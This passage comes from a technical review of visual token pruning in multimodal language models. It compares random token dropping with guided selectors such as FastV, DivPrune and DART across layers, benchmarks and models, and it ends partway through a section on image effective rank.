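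A second cut after layer 2 does not bring the same benefit. On InternVL3 at 88.9% pruning, Peng and colleagues report 64.0 for DivPrune alone and 62.4 for a lighter DivPrune cut followed by FastV. They conclude that chaining two existing methods does not help. MathVista again distorts the comparison, since every two-stage combination scores about 10 on it and every single-stage method scores between 21 and 27. Without MathVista, both score about 68.8, so the second cut makes no difference, as expected if attention after layer 2 is a weak guide to which tokens to keep.

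### The choice at moderate and high ratios

When a third of the tokens remain, the choice of layer makes little difference to random dropping. To match the average token budget in LLaVA-1.5, a drop after layer 2 must keep 166 tokens, compared with 192 at layer 0. If any one of four patches is enough to answer a question, this raises the chance of losing all four only from 20% to 26%. Letting the text attend to every image token for two layers could make up for a difference that small, and seems to on InternVL3. Dropping at layer 0 is simpler and works with any attention implementation, so a later random drop is worth using only if a test on the same model shows a gain.

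At a pruning ratio of 88.9%, layer 0 is clearly better by the same calculation, since the chance of a miss rises from 62% to 81%. The measured benefit of waiting two layers has also nearly disappeared.

The case for pruning after layer 2 is even weaker for guided methods. Selecting tokens by their attention scores at that layer does worse than random selection in many tests, and similarity-based rules do not need attention scores. On Qwen2.5-VL, DivPrune at layer 0 scores about 2 points higher than DART after layer 2 at every pruning ratio, and it processes fewer tokens.

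The middle layers are the better place for a question-guided cut if an earlier cut has already removed most of the tokens. The case for this is strongest at high pruning ratios and for questions about text, charts or other small details. On LLaVA-1.5's usual benchmarks, the second cut may add only a point. The extra tokens in the first half of the layers add little time. On Qwen3-VL-8B at 90% pruning, the method in *When Text Matters* produces its first word after 269 milliseconds, compared with 247 for FastV, 285 for VisPruner and 364 for the unpruned model.

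Sun and colleagues avoid the choice by training a small network to predict middle-layer attention from the visual and text tokens before the language model runs. Their method, MAP, can then use the question to choose which tokens to drop at layer 0, which also lets every layer use FlashAttention. It combines the predicted attention with a rule that favours tokens unlike those already kept. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, MAP retains 97.6% of the unpruned performance on the eight benchmarks that Takezoe and colleagues use, compared with 96.9% for LearnPruner at the same average budget. With 160 of 2,880 tokens on LLaVA-NeXT, it retains 97.5% over ten benchmarks and cuts the time per example from 278 to 90 milliseconds.

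## Dropping tokens in the deep layers

Even the better guided methods outperform random dropping only up to a certain depth. *All You Need Are Random Visual Tokens?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025; conference version titled *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*) identifies that depth. Each test drops tokens once, after a single layer, and removes the same share with random dropping as with every guided method.

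| Model | Benchmark | Pruning ratio | Layer from which guided methods no longer beat random dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | MME, POPE, ScienceQA | 90% | About 16 to 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | MME | 87.5% | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | TextVQA | 87.5% | 24 |

The range for LLaVA-1.5 comes from three benchmarks that rarely depend on small details. On Qwen2.5-VL, the crossover occurs three layers later for reading text than for general questions, and the same is probably true of LLaVA-1.5.

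### The contribution of a single token

To explain these crossovers, Wang and colleagues estimate how much each visual token can still contribute to the answer at a given layer:

1. Run the first i layers with the whole image and the question.
2. Delete every visual token except token k, run the remaining layers, and read the probability p_k that the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer.
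3. Delete token k as well, run the remaining layers again, and read the same probability, p_text.
4. Subtract one from the other: Iᵢ(k) = p_k − p_text.

Both runs start from text tokens that have already passed through i layers with the full image, so p_text reflects any image information they absorbed in those layers. A score near zero can therefore mean that the image token holds nothing useful, or that the text tokens have already absorbed its useful information. The measure also takes a lot of computation, with 577 runs of the remaining layers for one LLaVA-1.5 image at one layer. Because computing it requires the correct answer, it can help diagnose a pruning method but can't be used as one.

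Wang and colleagues applied five guided methods at different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and added up the scores of the tokens each one kept. They used 200 MME questions and kept 60, 148 or 292 tokens. Up to about layer 7, most of the guided methods retained more information than random dropping. DivPrune and DART retained more than FastV, SparseVLM and SGL, which takes its attention scores from a smaller model. After layer 10 the gap narrowed, and by layer 14 random dropping retained more than all five.

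At layer 14, all five guided methods fell below random dropping. A random draw of m tokens has an expected total information score of m times the average, so the guided methods were choosing tokens with below-average information.

The spread of the scores limits how much any selector can gain. If the scores have mean Ī and standard deviation σ, the average score of the tokens that remain after pruning at ratio r can never exceed

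Ī + σ · √(r / (1 − r))

At 90% pruning, the best possible selection is at most three standard deviations above the average, and at 50% pruning it is at most one. In LLaVA-1.5, the variation between tokens starts to shrink at layer 9. By layer 16, all tokens score close to zero, so even a perfect selector would gain almost nothing on these questions.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a similar pattern at deeper layers. With 1,000 questions from each benchmark, the totals for guided and random selection become almost identical at layer 21 on MME and layer 27 on TextVQA. The accuracies also meet at layer 21 on MME, but on TextVQA they meet three layers earlier than the totals, at layer 24.

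### Limits of the measure

Information and accuracy need not cross at the same layer, because the information total treats tokens as independent. Two near-identical patches of the same object each get a high score, although the second adds little once the model has the first. Conversely, two patches that each hold half of a word may both score low on their own. Double counting cannot explain DivPrune and DART's early lead, since both methods avoid near-duplicates.

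Wang and colleagues compared their measure with two alternatives by removing the lowest-scoring tokens under each and checking the model's accuracy. One alternative scores a token by how much the probability falls when only that token is removed from the full set. At layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did no better than their measure and was clearly worse at high pruning ratios. They attribute this to redundancy, since removing one of 576 tokens hardly changes the output and so gives little basis for ranking them.

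The other alternative averages the probability of every token in the correct answer. It gave worse pruning results on TextVQA, perhaps because errors early in an answer add noise to the later probabilities. But the average score still fell towards zero in the deep layers, so the decline does not depend on using only the first token.

That check covers short answers, such as those on a yes/no benchmark, where the first token is the whole answer. A model that has to locate an object may instead begin with a bracket, which it can predict without the image. The measure would then score every visual token near zero at every layer, even if the coordinates that follow depend heavily on the image.

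In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) replaced the image tokens at a later layer with the same tokens from an earlier one. The captions kept almost the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart. Doing the same with text tokens changed the output more as the distance grew. These results point to a different explanation for the decline than the loss of visual content suggested by Wang and colleagues' term, "vanishing token information".

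The same models need image tokens until late in the network to write good captions, so the later layers ignoring the image altogether cannot explain why such a swap is harmless. The image tokens probably change little with depth, and the deep layers probably stop using them once the text tokens contain the necessary image information.

Measurements of the text tokens fit this account. *HiDrop* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) paired the same question with different images in LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared the question's vectors. The vectors were nearly the same across images in the shallow layers and began to differ clearly only in the middle layers.

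### How late all image tokens can go

The information horizon is the layer after which removing all of a model's visual tokens doesn't hurt its performance on a given task. Wang and colleagues found it by removing every visual token at one layer and repeating the test at different layers. In *Find the Fungible*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an explicit tolerance, defining the horizon as the first layer after which removal lowers the score by no more than 1% of its original value. They number layers from zero, so the table lists their figures plus one, which is the number of layers that process the image.

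| Source | Model | Earliest horizons | Latest horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | About 15 or 16 (general questions) | About 24 (reading text) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | About 20 (MME, POPE, ScienceQA) | About 27 (TextVQA, OCRBench) |
| Wang and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B (36 layers) | About 20 (MME, POPE, ScienceQA) | About 34 (TextVQA, OCRBench) |
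| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | 11 (AI2D, science diagrams) | 32 (ChartQA) |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) | 17 (MME perception, MMBench, AI2D) | 28 (RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg) |

When the horizon equals the number of layers, no early removal stays within the tolerance. This happens for charts on LLaVA-1.5 and for two RefCOCO variants on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5 has a horizon of 19 or 20 on the RefCOCO benchmarks, so the order of the tasks differs between models.

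Across all 14 of Fu and colleagues' metrics, the median horizon is 19 layers on LLaVA-1.5 and 22 on Qwen2.5-VL. Allowing a 5% loss lowers the medians to 16.5 and 20, but LLaVA-1.5 still needs the image in late layers for charts and documents. A single layer can also make a large difference. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 loses much of its score if the image is removed after 14 layers, but less than 1% if it is removed after 15.

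These layer numbers are approximate. Fu and colleagues located each horizon by binary search, which assumes that removing tokens later never does more harm than removing them earlier. But Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL scores highest on general benchmarks when image tokens are removed at layer 20, so scores do not always rise with later removal. A 1% tolerance is also very strict when scores are low. The LLaVA-1.5-7B models that Fu and colleagues trained score below 20 on ChartQA, so 1% is less than 0.2 points.

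Wang and colleagues conclude that the horizon moves deeper as tasks become more visually demanding and as models become more capable. The evidence for the first claim is strong, since the horizon is deeper for reading text than for general questions on all three models. The second claim is harder to support because the three models differ in many other ways. For general questions, the horizon is at about 50% of the model's depth on LLaVA-1.5, 71% on Qwen2.5-VL and 56% on InternVL3.5, so the newest model is closer to the oldest than to Qwen2.5-VL. For reading text, the horizon is at 75%, 96% and 94%, which fits the claim better.

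Removing all image tokens at one fixed layer works only if that layer is late enough for the hardest task. *HiDrop* removes them at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, after a test in which removal beyond layer 24 barely affected performance and removal in the middle layers made it collapse. Layer 25 agrees with Wang and colleagues' horizon for text but is too early for ChartQA and DocVQA in Fu and colleagues' results.

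### What the model still needs after the middle

Fu and colleagues also measured directly how long a model depends on the part of the image that holds the answer. At a given layer, they hid the tokens of the relevant region, hid an equal number of tokens elsewhere, and compared how much less likely the correct answer became. The measure covers every token of the answer. They used a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had retrained to accept merged image tokens. The table gives the remaining effect as a share of its value after layer 8:

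| Layers completed | RefCOCO | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 60% | 92% | 90% |
| 16 | 2% | 83% | 82% |
| 18 | 1% | 48% | 51% |
| 20 | 0% | 28% | 35% |
| 24 | 0% | 6% | 11% |

After layer 16, the model makes little use of image tokens to locate objects but still relies heavily on them to read text. Randomly dropping tokens at that depth should therefore barely affect object localization but substantially impair reading.

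The results match this prediction. Fu and colleagues' method, Varest, merges similar neighbouring patches before the language model, then keeps a quarter of the merged tokens halfway through it, using a trained scorer. Replacing the scorer with random selection at the same layer changes the score by less than 0.1 points on POPE, MMStar and MMBench. The loss on tasks that involve reading is much larger, averaged over four budgets:

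| Model | RefCOCO | TextVQA | ChartQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.4 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | −0.1 | −5.2 | −16.7 | −16.6 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the DocVQA loss is roughly a quarter of the model's score, though it is small in absolute terms because the model scores only about 20 there. The comparison somewhat favours the trained scorer, because the model was trained with the tokens this scorer selects and not with random ones. That could inflate the losses, but it is unlikely to explain why they appear almost only on tasks that involve reading.

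The harm from dropping image tokens also depends on the length of the answer. Ghosh and colleagues removed all image tokens at different depths of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models and compared three kinds of output for the same pictures. Early removal harmed single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions least. It did more harm when the answer had to include both the letter and the text of the option, and captions came close to the full model's only when the image tokens stayed until the later layers. Aggressive removal also harmed the final answer more when the models had to write out their reasoning first than when they answered directly.

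Scoring explains some of this contrast, because a model can guess the correct letter without the image, but a caption of the wrong scene gets little credit. A long answer also gives the model more chances to use the image. Most published crossovers between random and guided selection come from short answers, so they probably underestimate the depth at which random dropping becomes safe for captions and written reasoning.

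### Guided dropping early, random dropping late

Wang and colleagues propose using a guided method in the shallow layers, then dropping most of the remaining tokens at random in a deep layer. For the same average token budget, the late drop lets the early layers keep more tokens. For comparison, they also tested schedules that end by removing every visual token, as VTW does.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at an average of 64 tokens look impressive:

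| Early method | Early keep ratio, alone | Early keep ratio, with a late drop | Relative performance, alone | With a late random drop | With late removal of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | 11% | 17% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| DART | 5% | 10% | 83.7% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| FastV | 2% | 6% | 60.9% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

Random selection contributes very little to these gains. DivPrune improves by 2.5 points with a late random drop and by 2.2 when no image tokens remain. DART improves by 7.8 and 7.6 points, respectively. Almost all of the improvement comes from the larger early budget, which rises from about 63 to 98 tokens for DivPrune and from 29 to 58 for DART. DART and FastV also drop their tokens one layer earlier in the combined schedules, which frees more of the budget.

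DivPrune alone retains 92.4% with 64 tokens and 97.6% with 192. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of 94.4% for 98 tokens kept in every layer, almost the same as the two combined schedules achieve. Dropping most or all of the 98 tokens after layer 20 or 21 therefore seems not to lower scores on these benchmarks.

At an average of 192 tokens, there is little to gain. Randomly dropping image tokens in the late layers adds 0.3 points for DivPrune, 0.6 for DART and 0.5 for FastV, while removing all of them there adds 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively.

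VTW alone does far worse, retaining 83.2% at an average of 192 tokens and 59.3% at 64. It keeps every image token until it removes them all, so it has to remove them after about layer 11 to meet the first budget and about layer 4 to meet the second, both long before the horizon. VTW does poorly because the budget forces this early removal. On the same model, late removal works well when some tokens have already been dropped earlier to meet the budget.

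Peng and colleagues' results for VTW are harder to use. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VTW's average score rises from 21.6 at a pruning ratio of 66.7% to 27.7 at 88.9%. At a higher ratio, VTW should remove tokens earlier and score lower, so their implementation probably does not map ratios to layers in this way.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the tokens that survive the late random drop do matter. Wang and colleagues matched all schedules at an average of 50% of the tokens:

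| Schedule | TextVQA | DocVQA | OCRBench | Relative performance, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART alone | 82.1 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 92.7% |
| DART, then removal of all tokens | 76.3 | 86.5 | 73.3 | 91.4% |
| DART, then random | 82.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 | 93.9% |
| DivPrune alone | 83.1 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 96.7% |
| DivPrune, then removal of all tokens | 75.8 | 89.8 | 79.9 | 94.2% |
| DivPrune, then random | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.9% |

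Removing all image tokens at layer 26 of 28 lowers DART's TextVQA score by about 6 points and DivPrune's by about 7, while MME and MMBench scores hardly change. This is expected, since the horizon for text on this model is around layer 27. Keeping a random quarter of the original tokens from layer 25 onwards prevents the loss.

The benefit over using the guided method alone is small, though. DART gains 1.2 points overall, while DivPrune gains 0.2 and loses slightly on TextVQA and OCRBench. The late drop removes only about half of the remaining tokens for the last few layers, which raises the early budget by 3 percentage points. The abstract of the conference version describes DART with random dropping as state of the art at 93.9%, but DivPrune alone retains 96.7% in the paper's results.

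None of these schedules ends with a guided drop, so they cannot show whether random selection is as good as guided selection late in the network. The layer-by-layer curves are better evidence on that question.

Fu and colleagues' ablations provide a second test of the idea by comparing two versions of their method. One merges the image into a fixed number of tokens and keeps them throughout the model. The other starts with 60% more tokens and randomly drops three quarters of them halfway through, so both versions have the same average number of tokens across layers. At an average of 32 tokens, the random-drop version scores 1.0 points higher on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.6 points higher on the 13-billion-parameter version. At 224 tokens, it scores 3.0 and 0.4 points lower, respectively. On LLaVA-NeXT-8B, it scores lower at all four average token counts.

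The halfway point is earlier than the layers Wang and colleagues chose, and several of Fu and colleagues' benchmarks involve reading text. A larger early budget is worth most when very few tokens are available, while a premature random drop does the most harm when there was plenty of detail left to lose. (Fu and colleagues trained the two versions separately, so differences of a few tenths mean little.)

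Wang and colleagues also report that combining DART with a late random drop reduces latency on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 200.6 milliseconds with DART alone to 162.2, at an average of 64 tokens. The number of operations falls by only 3% and the stored keys and values by a similar share, so fewer tokens cannot explain the 19% reduction in latency, and a difference in implementation is more likely. In their introduction, they claim that GPU time is 73% lower than for the unpruned model, but the measured times, 127.4 and 47.1 milliseconds, give a reduction of 63%.

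### Why a second drop after layer 2 does not help

Peng and colleagues tested a similar combination and found that it performed worse than DivPrune alone. They removed two thirds of InternVL3-8B's visual tokens with DivPrune before the language model, then two thirds of the rest at random after layer 2. The combination scored 60.2, while DivPrune alone scored 64.0 with the same final number of tokens.

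Part of the gap comes from the MathVista column, which lowers every two-stage average. Even random dropping scores 21 or 25 there in one stage and 10 in two. Splitting a random draw into two random draws should hardly matter, so the test setup probably differed. (The column may also have the wrong heading. InternVL3 scores 69.7 on Math-Vision and 28.3 on MathVista in this table, while Qwen2.5-VL scores far higher on MathVista than on Math-Vision, which suggests that the InternVL3 headings are swapped.)

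| Schedule on InternVL3-8B, 88.9% pruned | Average of nine benchmarks | Without the MathVista column |
|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| DivPrune, then random | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| Random before the language model | 60.7 | 65.6 |
| Random, then random | 58.8 | 64.8 |

Leaving that column out reduces DivPrune's advantage over the combination from 3.9 points to 2.4. For random dropping, the loss from using two stages shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.8. The column therefore accounts for only part of DivPrune's apparent loss.

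The depth at which tokens are dropped explains the rest of the difference. In Peng and colleagues' schedule, the larger DivPrune selection is present for only 2 of 28 layers, before much image information has reached the text tokens. The random drop then breaks up DivPrune's carefully spread selection, and most of its advantage over random dropping disappears. In Wang and colleagues' schedule for LLaVA-1.5, the larger selection is present for 20 of 32 layers, and the random drop comes after the model has stopped using the image tokens on most of the benchmarks. Peng and colleagues also match the final number of tokens, so a late drop could not have given DivPrune a larger early budget in their test.

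### The saving from a late drop

Dropping random tokens at a later layer is safer but saves less. A drop after layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5 can reduce the average token count by at most 37.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL, dropping at the crossover layer allows a reduction of at most 25% for MME and about 14% for TextVQA. If InternVL3.5-8B has to keep its image tokens until layer 34 to read text, dropping them there saves only about 6%. For models that read text well, a late random drop therefore adds only a small saving to early pruning and cannot replace it.

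Removing image tokens at a fixed layer wastes computation on easy questions, because the layer must be late enough for the hardest ones. Fu and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing all remaining image tokens once the model's prediction for each input is stable and confident. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this rule removed the tokens for every POPE question, after an average of about 18.5 layers, but for only 23% of RefCOCO questions. Across three LLaVA models, it saved a further 9% to 13% of the image-token processing and lowered the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The losses were larger on reading tasks, at 1.4 points on DocVQA and 1.0 on TextVQA with LLaVA-NeXT-8B. When questions were processed one at a time, the repeated checks took longer than the processing they saved, and the average time per question on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 80.8 to 89.4 milliseconds.

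## Repeating the comparison on other tasks and models

A crossover measured on an average of benchmarks may not hold for any single task. On localization, most methods fail well before 90% of the image tokens are removed. On reading text, the best selection rule already beats random dropping by about 10 points when two thirds of the tokens are removed. The comparison also depends on the model. At high pruning ratios, FastV does far worse than random dropping on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, but better on InternVL3.

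### Locating an object

Wen and colleagues removed 77.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and tested it on eight splits of RefCOCO and its two variants, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. Mean accuracy was 57.8% for the unpruned model and 23% with random dropping, so random dropping keeps about 40% of the model's accuracy. The reported averages are plain mean accuracies, although the paper presents them as if the unpruned model scored 100%.

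| Selection | Mean accuracy | Share of unpruned accuracy | Correct answers, out of 808 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 57.8% | 100% | 467 |
| Random | 23.2% | 40% | 187 |
| Pooling | 22.7% | 39% | 183 |
| Window FastV | 20.2% | 35% | 163 |
| FastV | 18.8% | 33% | 152 |
| SparseVLM | 4.8% | 8% | 39 |

The last column is a reconstruction. All the printed scores are multiples of 1/101, within rounding, so each split probably had 101 questions and one answer moves a split's score by about a point. Over all 808 questions, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2 points if the outcomes are independent. Random dropping and pooling are effectively tied, since they are four answers apart and win four splits each. Random dropping leads FastV by 35 answers, about twice the standard error, and FastV wins none of the eight splits. This is reasonable but not strong evidence that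 FastV is worse.

SparseVLM is clearly last, though perhaps not because of the tokens it picks. Its score looks more like the collapse that renumbered positions cause.

Localization scores also start to fall at much lower pruning ratios than scores on other tasks do. Endo and colleagues used FastV's rule to prune image tokens after layer 3 of their SigLIP and Llama 2 model, and found that the localization score falls roughly linearly towards zero as the ratio rises. Removing half the tokens lowers the score by 45%, and removing 75% lowers it by 89%. The same 75% cut lowers scores by 4.8% on POPE, 3.7% on a counting benchmark and 0.1% on yes/no questions about spatial relations.

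Nearly half of that 89% loss comes from FastV's choice of tokens, since an evenly spaced grid recovers 22 of the 47 lost points. The grid's lead shrinks to 11 points with a better encoder. When Endo and colleagues added DINOv2 to SigLIP, the grid scored 38.3 on localization and ordinary attention scored 27.2. Pruning later also helps. With savings of 45% to 48% of the operations, FastV scores 29.1, while PyramidDrop and FEATHER, which keep more tokens until deeper layers, score 46.6 and 49.7. The unpruned model scores 53.2.

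Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, show that localization can survive even a 90% cut on a newer model. They correct for position bias by division. First they average the last text token's attention to each position over 1,000 photographs with a generic prompt, then they divide each new image's attention by that average. The highest-scoring tokens fill 70% of the budget. The remaining places go to the best tokens that are not neighbours of those already chosen, where being a neighbour depends on similar content and, for localization, also on adjacency in the image. The table gives the share of unpruned localization accuracy that each method retains:

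| Model | Pruning ratio | FastV | DART | DivPrune | D²Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 61.7% | 98.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 29.0% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 18.8% | 85.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 50% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 75% | 85.6% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 94.7% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 90% | 34.5% | 22.2% | 40.7% | 85.7% |

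The paper's introduction reports a 63.5-point lead over diversity-based methods at 90%, but that lead is over DART. The lead over DivPrune, the best competitor, is 45 points, which is still very large.

On LLaVA-1.5, DivPrune loses 38% of the accuracy after removing only a quarter of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute DivPrune's failures to its neglect of spatial structure, but that cannot be the main reason for this loss. Renumbered positions would explain it much better.

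*D²Pruner*'s localization results do not include a random baseline. Chien and colleagues' random baseline, which kept the tokens' original positions, is a rough substitute. At 50% pruning, it retained 80% of LLaVA-1.5's RefCOCO accuracy, about the same as FastV and DART in *D²Pruner*. The two experiments start from different unpruned scores, so this only suggests that neither FastV nor DART does much better than random dropping.

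### Reading text

OCRBench separates the selectors early. Peng and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 78.3 unpruned:

| Selection | Layer | 66.7% pruned | 77.8% pruned | 88.9% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | 0 | 65.4 | 57.5 | 40.8 |
| Random | 0 | 54.9 | 45.6 | 31.7 |
| DART | 2 | 58.2 | 50.7 | 37.7 |
| Random | 2 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 31.1 |
| FastV | 2 | 50.5 | 36.4 | 18.9 |

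Random dropping loses more than 23 points at the lowest ratio, which leaves a good selector plenty of room to improve on it. DivPrune scores 9 to 12 points higher than random dropping at every ratio, and the model reads better with 22% of the tokens chosen by DivPrune than with 33% chosen at random. FastV trails random dropping at the same layer by 3 points at the first ratio tested and by 12 at the last. Results are almost the same for the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, with DivPrune 10 to 13 points ahead of random dropping and FastV 5 to 12 behind.

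On LLaVA-1.5, FastV beats random dropping on OCRBench by 2.2 points at 66.7% pruning and 3.2 at 77.8%, but trails it by 2.3 at 88.9%. SparseVLM also falls behind, going from 3.3 points ahead to 2.4 behind. Wen and colleagues' TextVQA results show the same change for FastV, which leads by 1.9 points at 75% and trails by 0.4 at 88.9%, but SparseVLM stays ahead at both ratios. Attention after the first layers thus seems good enough to find text as long as the pruning ratio is not too high. However, LLaVA-1.5 scores only 30.2 on OCRBench even without pruning.

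The gap between guided selection and random dropping depends on the form of the question as well as its subject. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 88.9% pruning, FastV and random dropping after layer 2 both score 47.0 on the multiple-choice questions of SEED-Bench-2-Plus, but their OCRBench scores differ by 12 points. For TextVQA, Endo and colleagues point out that earlier pruning papers put the output of a text-recognition program into the prompt, so the model could partly read the answer there. Without that text, removing 75% of the tokens after layer 3 cut their model's TextVQA score by 42%.

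### Searching for a named object

Visual Haystacks is a yes/no test that should favour selectors that use the question. The model receives several pictures, has to find the one containing a named object, and then says whether a second object is in it. A rule that ignores the question cannot know which picture matters. These are the accuracies Wen and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 77.8% pruning:

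| Pictures | Unpruned | FastV | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 86.5% | 76.3% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 53.4% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 52.1% | 50.8% |

FastV leads in four of the five rows, but never by more than 2.8 points, and each score has an error of about 1.5 points. With ten pictures, even the unpruned model is barely above guessing, so that row can hardly distinguish the methods. The SparseVLM results are better evidence for using the question to select tokens. Given only the right picture, SparseVLM scores 81.3%, 6 points above random dropping, and Wen and colleagues report that it stays close to the unpruned model as pictures are added.

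They also ran FastV using attention from the last image token instead of the last text token, which removes the question's influence. With three pictures, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.8%, the same level as random dropping. The fall is within the error but in the expected direction.

### Shrinking the image instead

A variable-resolution model offers a baseline that LLaVA-1.5 cannot, which is to feed it a smaller picture. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, tested this on Qwen2-VL-7B. To remove a share C of the tokens, they divide the width and height by D, where

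1/D² = 1 − C

Removing 75% means halving each side, and removing 99% means dividing each by ten. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the shrunken image beats all four compression methods at every ratio:

| Tokens removed | Shrunken image | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| 88.9% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| 96% | 66.4% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 58.3% |
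| 99% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

(PruMerge+ is a version of PruMerge that adds evenly spaced tokens.) Part of the advantage may arise because a small picture is an ordinary input for Qwen2-VL, with a complete grid and regular positions, whereas a pruned sequence has gaps.

ChartQA is the clear exception. At 88.9% pruning, the shrunken image scores 24.8 and VisionZip 48.4. Liao and colleagues conclude that selection works as intended when a task needs fine detail. Their OCRBench results fit this less well, because at the same ratio the shrunken image scores 48.8 and DART, the best of the four, scores 41.0. Perhaps charts have small labels surrounded by empty space that a selector can skip, while many OCRBench images are close-ups of text that stays legible at a third of the size.

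Liao and colleagues then turned the baseline into a filter, called VTC-Bench, which works on any existing benchmark:

1. Run unpruned Qwen2-VL on every question, and discard the questions it gets wrong.
2. Run it again on images shrunk to match the compression ratio under test.
3. Keep only the questions it now gets wrong.
4. Score the compression methods on those.

The filter removes many easy questions and can greatly widen the gaps between methods. On POPE at 88.9%, FastV trails VisionZip by 6 points on the full benchmark and by 23 on the filtered one. The filter also carries over to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had no part in the filtering. On that model, FastV scores 39.1 on the filtered POPE questions and VisionZip scores 69.6. On OCRBench, though, the gap between DART and FastV is 14 or 15 points with or without the filter.

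Liao and colleagues go too far when they say that the filtered results overturn the advantage of shrinking. The shrunken image scores zero because the filter keeps only the examples it gets wrong. Any other method will score above zero, even one that guesses. If the filter kept only FastV's failures instead, FastV would score zero and shrinking would look good. The filtered set can rank the other methods against each other, but that ranking still lacks a row for random dropping.

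### Choosing questions that can tell selectors apart

If two selectors can differ on only a fraction f of a benchmark's questions, an accuracy gap of g points on those questions becomes a gap of f × g points on the whole benchmark. For example, a 30-point gap on a tenth of the questions becomes 3 points overall, which is easy to mistake for a tie.

A benchmark that needs the image can still be insensitive to a pruning method's flaws. Scores on most of Endo and colleagues' benchmarks collapse without the image, yet FastV's bias towards the bottom of the image hardly lowers them. Another quick check is to shuffle the positions of all the image tokens. This lowers the unpruned model's TextVQA score from 54.9 to 44.1 but its POPE score only from 87.4 to 86.6, so POPE is a poor test of whether a method preserves information about where things are.

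The scoring rule can also hide damage. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinPrune*, separate benchmarks that score only the first token of the answer, such as MMBench, POPE and ScienceQA, from those that score the full answer. They let InternVL-3.5-8B process the whole image and then, before it wrote its second token, deleted everything stored about the image. This changed at most 0.54% of answers on the first group but 45.5% on TextVQA. The first result follows from the setup, because the first token was already fixed. These benchmarks therefore can't test methods that delete tokens during writing, but ordinary pruning happens earlier and can change the first token.

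A more useful comparison for ordinary pruning comes from the same paper. Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the same model's image tokens at layer 0 and then briefly fine-tuned the model for each selector:

| Selection | MMBench | POPE | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.2 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| DivPrune | 86.1 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 59.8 |
| DART | 84.8 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 61.5 |
| TwinPrune | 85.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 63.9 |

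TwinPrune favours tokens that differ from their neighbours and merges the others into those tokens. If a paper reported only the first three columns, random dropping would seem as good as the other methods, but on TextVQA it is 15 to 19 points behind. Longer answers may not fully explain this gap, because TextVQA also depends on smaller details.

A filter for testing selection against chance could borrow Liao and colleagues' idea and replace the shrunken image with random dropping:

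1. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly with the full image and incorrectly with none.
2. Run random dropping at the target ratio and layer with, say, ten draws per question.
3. Discard the questions that survive all ten draws, since a selector has almost nothing to gain on them.
4. On the rest, compare the guided method with fresh random draws.

Fresh draws matter because random dropping may get a question right half the time but wrong in the draws used for filtering. Counting those same failures against it would make any competitor look better. The full benchmark's score should appear beside the filtered one because it shows how often the difference matters in ordinary use.

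### Plain and cluttered images

The better kind of guided selection depends on the picture. Baek, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePruner*, measure how varied an image's tokens are by their effective rank. They take the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, scale them to sum to one, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

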